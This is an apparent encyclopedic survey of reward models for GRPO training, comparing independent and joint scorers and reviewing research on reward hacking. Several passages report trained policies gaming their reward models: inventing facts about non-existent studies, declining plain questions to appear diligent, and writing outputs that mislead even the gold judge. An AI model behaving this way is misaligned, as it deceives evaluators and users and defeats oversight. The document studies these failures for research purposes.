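# Scoring outputs jointly or separately: group-relative reward models and reward hacking

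## Reward models, group-based training and reward hacking

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs during training, in place of a human judge. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an output such as a translation, a story or an image. The reward model gives the output a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Most reward models score each output separately, but a group-relative reward model scores several outputs to the same prompt together by comparing them with one another. Its developers hope that this will distinguish between outputs of nearly equal quality and make the scores harder for the policy to exploit.

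Developers need reward models because many tasks have no automatic check. A program can verify a sum or run a unit test, but it cannot determine whether a reply to a distressed patient is good. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. They argue that learned reward models remain valuable for such work because they capture qualities that people struggle to write down as rules. Paying people to score every output is impractical, since one run in the study, with 512 outputs a step for 200 steps, needed about 100,000 scores.

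### How a reward model learns and scores

The usual training data are pairs. For a prompt x, someone has marked one output, y⁺, as better than another, y⁻. Such verdicts cost less to collect at scale than scores for single outputs, as Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *IRPM*. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the verdicts to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of output y, the probability that y⁺ wins is

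Pr(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

When the two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better output leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the probability or the loss.

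A Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on comparisons between outputs, but after training it scores each output separately. It takes one prompt and one output and returns a number that doesn't depend on the policy's other outputs. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs the number directly, and researchers call any model with this design discriminative.

A generative reward model writes text before giving its judgement. In Song and colleagues' version, it writes a critique of an output and then a score. Since the critique varies from one run to the next, the score for the same output can vary too. Some generative models score one output, some pick the better of two, and some rank a whole list. Comparing all pairs requires a number of judgements that grows with the square of the number of outputs. When a model scores a list, an output's score can change if the other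 outputs in the list change.

A reward model that ranks responses well does not automatically improve training. *RRC* (2026), a paper on turning rankings into rewards, reports that generative models clearly outperform discriminative ones at ranking responses when both learn from the same preference data. But the generative models brought only marginal improvements when used to supply scores in reinforcement learning.

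### Group Relative Policy Optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), a paper on language models for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The established method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network about the size of the policy to predict rewards, which provides a baseline for judging each output. GRPO drops this network and calculates the baseline from the rewards of several outputs to the same prompt.

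1. The policy samples a group of G outputs to one prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64, while groups of 8 or 16 are common in later experiments.
2. The reward model assigns the outputs rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_G.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, the number that says how strongly to reinforce or discourage that output: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
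4. An update raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of the change. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of a reference model, discourages it from wandering off.

If three translations of one sentence all score 10, the mean is 10, all three advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from this prompt. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) If the scores are instead 10, 9 and 8, the mean is 9, the population standard deviation is about 0.82, and the advantages are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

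Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would produce the same advantages as 10, 9 and 8, because GRPO compares each reward only with the others in its group. Scores of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 would too, because dividing by the group's standard deviation puts small and large gaps on the same scale. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Baldo and colleagues used, subtract the mean but skip the division. In those versions, 10, 9 and 8 give advantages of +1, 0 and −1, while 10, 9.9 and 9.8 give +0.1, 0 and −0.1.

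Training a policy with GRPO does not require a comparative reward. In step 2, the reward model may score each output without seeing the others, and step 3 then compares those scores arithmetically. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) correctly describes the advantage as entirely a matter of an output's value relative to its peers, but that description doesn't cover how the reward model arrived at the values. Shao and colleagues remark that group-relative advantages suit reward models because these learn from comparisons, but they mean the comparisons in the reward model's training data.

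A group-relative reward model moves the comparison into step 2. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built such a model for machine translation in *GRRM*, and they express the contrast as two functions. An independent scorer maps a prompt and one output to one number, while a joint scorer maps a prompt and G outputs to G numbers. If an independent scorer gives 10 both to a good translation and to one with a subtle error, no later subtraction can recover the difference. A joint scorer receives both translations together, so it could give them 10 and 8.

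When each reward depends only on its own output, subtracting the group mean reduces noise and leaves the expected direction of training unchanged. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this guarantee fails once rewards depend on the rest of the group, so a joint scorer can change what the policy is trained to do.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

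A reward model is a proxy for true quality, and the policy trains on the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how this can go wrong. Write proxy(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and true(π) for its average true reward. The two reward functions form a hackable pair if some two policies π and π′ satisfy

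proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition for language models, taking both averages over prompts and the policy's responses to them.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cleaning robot. Cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but the proxy awards one point per room. The proxy misses these differences but is still safe, because no set of rooms that it ranks higher is truly worth less. If the kitchen were worth 3 points, the proxy would no longer be safe, because it would rank cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above cleaning the kitchen alone. A reward model that gives equal scores to translations of unequal quality resembles this proxy.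 Whether that leads to hacking depends on how large the missed differences are and what the policy can trade against them.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, if the set of policies includes every possible randomised one, a pair of rewards is unhackable under the formal definition only when one of them is constant. Practically every useful reward model is therefore hackable by this definition. The definition requires only that some change of policy would raise the modelled reward while lowering the true one, whereas experimenters want to know whether training produces such a change. In experimental work, reward hacking usually means that the policy raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors while true quality stalls or falls.

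Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward but lowers independently judged quality, even if the policy remains better than when it began. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan count a policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the policy it started from. If a policy's quality rises from 50 to 70 and then falls to 60, it has been over-optimised but has not hacked its reward by their definition. Studies that appear to disagree about whether hacking occurred sometimes differ only in which threshold they use.

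### Measuring it with a gold reward

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing true quality at many points in training, and collecting that many human ratings is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense with a method that much later work copied. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this gold model and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, without using those scores in training. They optimised with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

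The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods as optimisation against the proxy continued. It followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α controls the early gain and β controls the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies and more preference data improved the results. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, making the policy stop sooner on the same curve without improving the curve itself.

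The same rise and fall has since appeared under GRPO and with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubrics (lists of criteria) that a cheap language model checked, and used a stronger language model as the gold judge. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Baldo and colleagues replaced the gold judge with outside benchmarks. When they trained on a Bradley–Terry reward alone, the counselling benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward kept rising. In their creative-writing run, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the bad patterns they had found did not prevent further hacking.

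The gold reward does not always collapse, however. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies in groups of eight against Bradley–Terry proxies, with a KL penalty and two gold models. They calculated that the gold reward did not support 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain, yet the gold reward levelled off. The policies learned different behaviours depending on the proxy. One proxy rewarded confident specifics, and its policies invented details about non-existent studies, laws or towns in 97% to 100% of probes. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and its policies left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

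The size of a reward model's error therefore matters less than which outputs it affects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates true reward by the same constant for every output. This proxy still ranks outputs perfectly, so best-of-n sampling against it does no harm. The important question for joint scoring is whether reading outputs side by side removes the errors that training pushes the policy towards.

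Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, so each tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before. Allowing more divergence than the data can support risks over-optimisation. Their tests selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so the law remains untested in policy training.

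The gold model can also fail. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large open-weight language model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its verdicts. All the judges that scored without reasoning first, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking, and the larger ones only delayed it. Policies trained against judges that did reason first earned high gold scores, but the researchers read the outputs and found that these policies had learned to write in ways that misled the gold judge too. A rising gold score is good evidence of improvement only while the policy is not misleading the gold judge, and checking the outputs with a different kind of judge or a human reader makes that evidence much stronger.

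### Two claims to test

The case for group-relative reward models rests on two claims, both made in the GRRM paper by Yang and colleagues. The first is that a model that reads each output alone misses fine differences, giving similar outputs the same score or the wrong order, which leaves GRPO with little or nothing useful to learn from. The second is that joint scores are harder to exploit, so a policy trained on them keeps improving where one trained on separate scores would start reward hacking.

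A joint scorer can rank outputs accurately and still be vulnerable to reward hacking. For example, it might order near-identical translations correctly but give too much credit for a confident tone. Comparing outputs also won't reveal a flaw they all share. Liu and colleagues report a similar case. One of their judges, which compared outputs in pairs without reasoning first, agreed with the gold judge on 90% of test pairs, but the policy they trained against it still showed severe reward hacking.

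## How a model scores several outputs together

Some joint scorers write a comparison of the outputs before scoring them, some give the scores directly, and some predict a ranking that the training algorithm converts into rewards. Other methods have a judge compare two outputs at a time, then combine its verdicts into scores for the whole group. The design determines how much one output's score can depend on the others and how many times the model must run.

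DeepSeek-GRM, which Zijun Liu and colleagues introduced in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), was an early generative model that could score either one output or several. It writes principles suited to the prompt, then a critique based on them, and finally whole-number scores. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the method for creative writing but limited it to pairs. They found that pairs made training simpler and judgements more accurate, and suggested that extra outputs distract the judge. The developers of GRRM, the translation judge, argued instead that one call should cover the whole group, because scoring a group through pairs requires too many calls.

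### Writing a comparison before the scores

Yang and colleagues built GRRM (Group Relative Reward Model) from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters. GRRM takes a source sentence and two to four translations, then writes a step-by-step comparison, a ranking such as B > A, and finally a whole-number score from 0 to 10 for each translation. In one example, the source sentence names the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. GRRM's comparison included the fact that translation A omitted "Circuit", and the model ranked B above A with scores of 10 and 7. Because GRRM receives all the translations before it writes its assessment, each score can depend on all of them.

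The training data came from about 18,800 Chinese–English examples. A translation model produced two, three or four translations of each source sentence. Groups of four were three times as common as each of the smaller sizes. The researchers added the human reference translation to about half the groups so that more groups would contain a good translation. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a large Google model, then ranked and scored the translations in each group together to provide the training targets.

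GRRM first learned to imitate these annotations and was then trained with reinforcement learning on the same data. In this second stage, GRRM was the policy and generated eight assessments of each group. A fixed formula with three parts determined the reward for each assessment. Let qᵢ be the target score of translation i and sᵢ the score GRRM gives it.

- **Ranking accuracy.** A pair counts as correct if sᵢ − sⱼ has the same sign as qᵢ − qⱼ. Ties count too, so two translations with equal targets must receive equal scores. The reward R_acc is the share of pairs that are correct.
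- **Margin.** For each pair, the error is δ = |(sᵢ − sⱼ) − (qᵢ − qⱼ)|. The pair earns 1 if δ is 0, 0.6 if δ is 1, 0.2 if δ is 2, and nothing if δ is larger. The reward R_margin is the average over all pairs.
- **Consistency gate.** The gate C is 1 if the written ranking matches the order of the scores exactly, and 0 otherwise.

The total reward is C × (R_acc + R_margin), with a maximum of 2.

Suppose the targets for translations A, B and C are 10, 7 and 7, and GRRM scores them 9, 7 and 6. GRRM places A above B and C, as it should, but separates B from C when they should tie, so R_acc is 2/3. The score gap is off by 1 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 1 for B and C, so R_margin is (0.6 + 1 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.73. If the written ranking is A > B > C, the total is 1.40. If it were A > B = C, the total would be zero because the ranking would contradict the scores, even though it would match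 the targets.

Scores of 4, 1 and 1 would earn the full reward of 2, because the formula uses only differences between scores. This stage therefore does not reward GRRM for keeping its scores on an absolute scale. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best of four bad translations may still receive a high score, and they suggest adding a measure of absolute quality. A penalty on the whole group would have little effect by itself under GRPO, which subtracts the group mean.

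An example in the paper's appendix shows how scoring translations together can expose an error. The Chinese source sentence advertises a "seven-five discount" on all dishes, meaning customers pay 75% of the price. Translation A offers 75% off and translation B offers 25% off, so only B is right. The judge gave both translations a 10 when it scored them separately, but it gave A a 1 and B a 10 when it scored them together. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger general-purpose model that the researchers prompted for the task, so the example doesn't show what the trained 7-billion-parameter GRRM would do.

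In a group of only these two translations, the separate scores give both an advantage of zero, while the joint scores give A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1.

Each translation is fluent and plausible by itself. A judge who sees both can tell that at least one is wrong because they give different discounts, but the judge still needs to know how Chinese discounts work to choose B. Although comparing the translations can't supply that knowledge, it helps a judge who has it but doesn't apply it when reading only one.

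GRRM scores a whole group in one call, whereas an independent generative model writes a separate assessment of each translation. GRRM still generates text one token at a time, so it is slower than a discriminative reward model. Its developers also warn that accuracy may fall for groups much larger than those in its training data, so they sampled four translations per prompt when they used GRRM to train a translation policy.

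### Scoring the group in one pass

A joint scorer doesn't have to write anything. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, who are a different team from GRRM's, built a discriminative joint scorer for prompts that can include images or video. They started from Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it on 436,000 preference examples, about 35% of which contained more than two outputs. The model scores a group in four steps:

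1. The software joins the prompt and all the outputs into one sequence, with a separator token between outputs.
2. The model processes the sequence once, producing a vector of numbers for each token.
3. For each output, the software takes the vector at the last token, which can carry information from the whole output.
4. A small two-layer network turns each of these vectors into a score.

If r₁, …, r_N are the scores and r_best is the score of the output that people preferred, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

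loss = −log( e^(r_best) / (e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_N)) ).

With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. With four outputs scored 2, 1, 0 and 0, where the first is preferred, the fraction is about 0.61 and the loss about 0.49. Swapping the scores of the second and third outputs wouldn't change the loss, because it depends only on how the preferred output's score compares with the others. GRRM's formula, by contrast, rewards the correct order of every pair. The team also tried a loss based on the complete order, but the simpler one gave slightly better average accuracy.

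The model uses causal attention, so the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The first output's score therefore depends only on the prompt and that output. The second output's score can also depend on the first output, but only the last output's score can depend on the entire group. The model can still compare outputs by setting each later score higher or lower based on the outputs before it.

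This asymmetry could lead the model to favour certain positions, so the researchers shuffled the outputs at random during training to stop it from learning that better outputs tend to appear in a particular place. The first output's score still can't reflect the others, so the same group could receive different scores in a different order. GRRM doesn't have this asymmetry because it assigns scores after reading all the outputs, although a generative judge can favour certain positions for other reasons.

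A joint model saves time mainly by processing the prompt only once. Yang and colleagues compared their model with an independent scorer built on the same base model, running both on one Nvidia H100 chip. With four outputs, the joint model was up to 3.9 times as fast on video prompts and about twice as fast on image prompts. Video accounts for most of the tokens in a video prompt, and the independent scorer processed it again for every output. An independent scorer that reused the processed video could eliminate much of this difference.

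When the team increased the number of outputs from 2 to 16 on a sample of 30 videos, the joint model's scoring time stayed nearly constant, while the independent scorer's grew in proportion to the number of outputs. The accuracy tests covered groups of up to four outputs. The joint model gives no reasons for its scores, so a researcher who suspects reward hacking has no written assessment to inspect.

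### Predicting an order

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Ranking Reward Model that puts a list of outputs in order without scoring them. It is a language model with a classification layer that predicts the order, and it is also trained with a cross-entropy loss. Four outputs have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so choosing among them quickly becomes impractical as the list grows. The researchers had the model rank four outputs at a time.

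The researchers built the joint model's training rankings mainly from reasoning problems with checkable answers, placing every correct output above every incorrect one. If two outputs were both correct or both incorrect, their order usually followed the scores of an independent reward model. Where that model had scored an incorrect output above a correct one, the researchers discarded its scores and had a stronger language model rank the outputs. The joint model therefore learned fine distinctions largely from an independent reward model's scores. If it ranks outputs better than such a model, the improvement could come from reading them together or from this filtering of the data.

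The policy sampled eight outputs per prompt, twice as many as the Ranking Reward Model can handle at once. Niu and colleagues split them into two subgroups of four, ranked each subgroup separately and then merged the results. The merging rule sorts all eight outputs by three criteria in turn:

1. Correct outputs come before incorrect ones.
2. Among correct outputs, shorter ones come first, with lengths grouped into bands of 2,048 tokens.
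3. Outputs that are still level follow their rank within their own subgroup.

Suppose all eight outputs are correct and similar in length. The winners of the two subgroups then tie for first place, although the model never compared them. If one subgroup contains the four best outputs, its second-best output still ranks below the winner of the weaker subgroup. The paper doesn't explain how the merge works for open-ended writing, where there is no correct answer to sort by. The researchers avoided the problem in tests that required only the best of eight or 16 outputs by running another round among the subgroup winners.

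For tasks without a checkable answer, an output with rank r receives a reward of (R − r) / (R − 1), where R is the rank of the worst output. Eight distinct ranks give evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0. For tasks with a checkable answer, the reward is the correctness score plus a small bonus, 0.1 × tanh(R/r − 1). The best of eight gains about 0.1, the fourth about 0.076 and the last nothing, so the bonus can separate equally correct outputs without outweighing correctness. A further rule keeps a correct output's advantage at or above −0.001 and an incorrect output's at or below +0.001.

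Evenly spaced rewards don't reflect how much the outputs differ in quality. Four nearly identical stories would receive the same rewards as four stories of very different quality. This protects training from extreme scores, but an arbitrary order among equally good outputs then affects the policy as much as a meaningful one. GRRM can give tied scores and learns to match the size of the gaps, although dividing by the group's standard deviation later removes part of that information.

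Training with the Ranking Reward Model took slightly less compute than training with an independent one. Niu and colleagues estimated that 100 steps of policy training took 79.1 GPU-hours with the ranking model, 85.5 with an independent reward model and 72.8 with only an automatic check of the answers.

### Building group scores from pairs

A judge that compares two outputs can also provide rewards for a larger group. The most thorough method compares every pair. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used it to train an image generator, sampling eight images for each prompt. The judge decides which of two images is better, and the reward for image i is its win rate:

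wᵢ = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1).

GRPO then calculates advantages from the win rates in the usual way. If the judge's verdicts put eight images in a consistent order, the win rates are 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. Niu and colleagues' formula assigns the same rewards to eight distinct ranks.

Win rates can also reflect disagreement among the verdicts. If image A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each image in this group of three has a win rate of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. A model that must rank the images in a strict order would put one of them first.

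Eight images form 28 pairs. The paper's formula covers ordered pairs, so scoring takes 56 calls if the judge compares each pair in both orders, or 28 if one verdict counts for both. The extra calls help when a judge has a strong position preference. If each pair is judged in both orders, a judge that always chose the first image would give every image the same win rate, and the policy would learn nothing from that preference.

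Jia and colleagues reduced the number of calls by comparing each output with only one other. Their judge, built on a 32-billion-parameter language model, reads a prompt and two texts, writes principles and a critique, and gives each text a score from 0 to 10, with decimals allowed. During reinforcement learning, the judge earned +1 for scoring the preferred text at least two points higher, and proportionally less for a smaller lead, so a one-point lead earned 0.5. It earned 0 for a tie and −1 for scoring the preferred text lower. This encouraged the judge to give the two texts clearly different scores.

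The method for training the policy is called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of outputs.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares the other outputs with the reference.
4. An output that beats the reference receives an advantage of +1, and one that does not receives −1. If the judge votes more than once, the output must win every vote.
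5. The algorithm skips the prompt if the results are too one-sided. With the paper's threshold, a group of 16 is dropped when at least 13 of its values are the same.

BRPO uses these values directly, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. With one vote per comparison, they give a noisy estimate of the win rate that takes little compute. An output that beats five of its seven rivals has a 5/7 chance of receiving +1 when the reference is one of those rivals, so its average advantage is 2 × 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43, but in any single step it receives either +1 or −1. Two outputs that both beat the reference receive the same advantage, even if one is much better.

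The filter in step 5 deals with unusually strong or weak references, which would give nearly every output the same value. The researchers considered using a good output from an earlier training step as the reference, but rejected this because the old output soon became too easy to beat as the policy improved.

A knockout tournament also needs few calls. Each match eliminates one output, so eight outputs need seven matches. ArenaRL, a 2026 method for training agents, uses a seeded tournament, where a preliminary ranking keeps the strongest outputs apart in the early rounds. Producing that ranking by comparing one output with each of the other seven adds seven comparisons, for a total of 14.

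A plain knockout leaves many ties, because four of the eight outputs lose in the first round and two more lose in the semi-finals. Breaking these ties requires more information, such as the seeding or the scores from each match. A wrong verdict also matters more in a knockout. It can eliminate the best output in the first round, whereas it would lower that output's win rate by only 1/7 if the judge compared every pair.

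### Judge calls for a group of eight

The table compares how many times each method runs its judge on a group of eight outputs. GRRM and the Ranking Reward Model are listed with two calls because their developers used them on at most four outputs at a time.

| Method | Judge calls | Outputs per call | Result for each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scoring | 8 | 1 | Score |
| GRRM | 2 | 4 | Score relative to its subgroup |
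| Multi-response discriminative model | 1 | 8 | Score |
| Ranking Reward Model | 2 | 4 | Rank within its subgroup |
| All-pairs win rates | 28 or 56 | 2 | Win rate |
| BRPO | 7 per vote | 2 | +1 or −1 |
| Knockout tournament | 7, or 14 with seeding as above | 2 | Round reached |

GRRM scores each translation relative to the others in its subgroup, so an 8 in one subgroup may represent a worse translation than a 6 in the other. The scores from the two GRRM calls therefore could not be used as one set of eight. The developers would need a rule for merging them, a second round of comparisons or a version of GRRM trained on larger groups.

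The number of calls is only a rough guide to the compute and time required. A discriminative model makes a single pass per call and writes no text, while a generative judge may write a long analysis each time. GRRM's assessments could be up to 4,096 tokens long during its own training. Pairwise calls can run in parallel when the judge compares every pair or uses one reference, but each round of a knockout has to wait for the previous one.

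The differences in the number of calls grow with the size of the group. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 outputs per prompt. Judging every pair of them once would take 2,016 calls, while using one output as a reference and comparing each of the others with it would take 63.

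## The argument that separate scores miss fine differences

Joint scorers need special training data and pairwise judges need many calls, so they are worth using only if scoring outputs separately loses information that training needs. Yang and colleagues, who built GRRM, argue that a judge reading each output alone gives many of them exactly the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them. Wang and colleagues, who built Pref-GRPO, argue that separate scores often differ by tiny, unreliable amounts, which GRPO turns into large updates. These problems have different causes, and a small change to GRPO fixes only the second.

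### Identical scores

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why a judge that scores each output separately produces ties. It misses small differences in wording, and it accepts a fluent but wrong translation because it has no better one to compare it with. The result is score saturation, where many outputs receive the top score although their quality differs.

How much this matters depends on how often whole groups tie. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated this for tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, all G answers in a group receive the same mark with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On a dataset of about 216,000 maths problems with known success rates, 44% of groups of eight tied in this way. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often groups tie when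 a judge's scores saturate. If a judge gives 90% of outputs a 10 and the rest a 9, independently of one another, about 66% of groups of four will tie completely.

A group whose outputs all get the same score wastes compute but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction. When the outputs are equally good, their advantages should be zero, and a joint scorer that rated some above others would do harm.

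Some methods deal with ties without comparing outputs. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards tied groups and samples more to replace them. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding artificial outputs with a reward of zero to a group in which every answer is correct. With eight correct answers and one artificial zero, each correct answer has an advantage of 1/3, so training reinforces all eight equally and doesn't favor the best one. Neither method recovers a quality difference that the judge missed.

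Exact ties are mainly a problem for generative judges that give whole-number scores. A discriminative reward model outputs a decimal, so two different translations almost never tie. Yang and colleagues also say that the Bradley–Terry loss teaches such models to rank. Their argument about ties therefore counts against generative judges that score outputs separately, but not against every independent scorer.

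### Nearly identical scores

Wang and colleagues point out that image reward models, which give decimal scores, often score similar images almost the same. An image's advantage is Δrᵢ/σ, where Δrᵢ is its score minus the group mean and σ is the group's standard deviation. Treating σ as a constant within the group, they show that dividing by it multiplies the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update, by 1/σ. This factor is large when the scores are close. They call the result an "illusory advantage", because a gap that reflects only the reward model's error can look like a clear difference in quality.

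In the conclusion that the gradient's size is proportional to 1/σ, the factor 1/σ measures how much dividing by σ enlarges the update. The advantages themselves don't grow without limit as scores converge, because the gaps Δrᵢ shrink along with σ and the mean of the squared advantages is always 1.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in training agents to plan trips and write research reports. They treat each score as true quality plus noise. As an agent improves, its outputs become more alike and their scores bunch together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they had the judge score the same outputs repeatedly for one example query, each output's score varied from run to run about as much as the scores differed between outputs. They call this "discriminative collapse".

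Within a single group, dividing by σ scales real differences and noise by the same factor, so it can't make the scores less reliable. It does harm by giving a group whose scores are mostly noise as much influence on training as one with clear differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves that the minimum noise in a prompt's standardised gradient estimate is inversely proportional to its reward variance. If nothing else changes, cutting the variance to a hundredth raises that minimum a hundredfold.

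But a policy can exploit an error only if the error is consistent, so noise alone does not explain reward hacking. Random errors favour a dark image in one step and a bright one in the next, and they partly average out. Wang and colleagues saw dark images after training against one reward model, which suggests that the model had a small but consistent bias towards them. The division would enlarge this bias along with every other difference in score.

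### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. This change was meant to stop GRPO from giving extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by output length.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so tiny gaps between scores give tiny advantages, and noise of that size barely changes the policy. Identical scores still give zero advantages, so Dr. GRPO doesn't solve the problem of ties.

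Several experiments support removing the division when scores are detailed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing it improved both the quality and the variety of outputs under a Bradley–Terry-style reward, but made little difference when the reward was a reliable right-or-wrong mark. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the policy trained without the division learned faster and reached a higher peak reward.

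*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows how severe the amplification can be. In its experiments, agents were trained on long tasks that they seldom completed, with a tiny extra reward for making good predictions. When every attempt in a group failed, the main reward was zero for all of them, so all the variation came from the extra reward. The division then enlarged that variation to full size. Removing only the division turned a catastrophic training run into a benign one.

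However, *GDPO* (2026) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation failed when training combined several rewards. Small language models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Standard GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time, compared with 0% without the division, and average accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.3%. The paper's own method, which standardises each reward separately, reached 81% correct formatting. Removing the division is therefore a sensible baseline for a single detailed reward, but it isn't safe in every setting.

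Yang and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation when they trained GRRM, and they describe the set-up for their translation policy as largely the same. They also shrank the translation rewards to a range of 0 to 0.1 to make updates smaller, which would have had almost no effect if they had still been dividing. Amplified noise therefore probably did not cause the reward hacking they saw with separate scores.

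### The errors that subtraction leaves behind

To see what joint scoring could add, it helps to split a score into three parts:

scoreᵢ = qᵢ + b + eᵢ

Here qᵢ is the true quality of output i, b is an offset that applies to every output for the prompt, and eᵢ is an error specific to that output. Writing q̄ and ē for the group averages, subtracting the mean score gives

scoreᵢ − mean = (qᵢ − q̄) + (eᵢ − ē).

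GRPO already cancels the offset b, so a judge can score every legal translation too low and every poem too high without changing the advantages. Joint scoring can therefore help only by reducing the output-specific errors or by rearranging them in a way that improves the order or spacing of the scores.

When a scale has a maximum, a generous judge that scores outputs separately can miss differences between them. Suppose two translations deserve 9 and 7, and the judge is three points too generous to both. On an open-ended scale they would score 12 and 10, which preserves the two-point gap. On a scale that stops at 10, both score 10, because the cap lowers the better translation's score by two points and leaves the other unchanged. A joint judge, which sees both translations, could use lower scores to separate them.

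Joint scoring could also reduce errors caused by a generative judge being stricter in some runs than in others. With separate calls, a lenient run can make one output look better than it is. In a joint call, the same strictness applies to the whole group, so it cancels when the outputs are compared. If strictness varies between calls with a standard deviation of 1 point, it adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points to the gap between two separately scored outputs, and none to the gap between jointly scored ones. Averaging four separate calls per output would halve that noise, so a fair test should give both methods similar compute. A discriminative model normally gives the same output the same score every time, so it has no such noise to remove.

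Comparing outputs can also give a judge information, as with the translations that offered different restaurant discounts. It does much less to correct a consistent bias, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit. If a judge overrates long answers, seeing a long answer next to a short one won't necessarily correct the error and might make the length more noticeable.

### Wider spread is not enough

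Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread the rewards out from 0 to 1. Suppose a reward model scores four images 0.701, 0.702, 0.700 and 0.703. If a pairwise judge agrees with this ranking, the win rates are 1/3, 2/3, 0 and 1.

| Image | Score | Win rate | Score minus mean | Win rate minus mean | Standardised advantage from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.701 | 1/3 | −0.0005 | −0.167 | −0.45 |
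| B | 0.702 | 2/3 | +0.0005 | +0.167 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.700 | 0 | −0.0015 | −0.500 | −1.34 |
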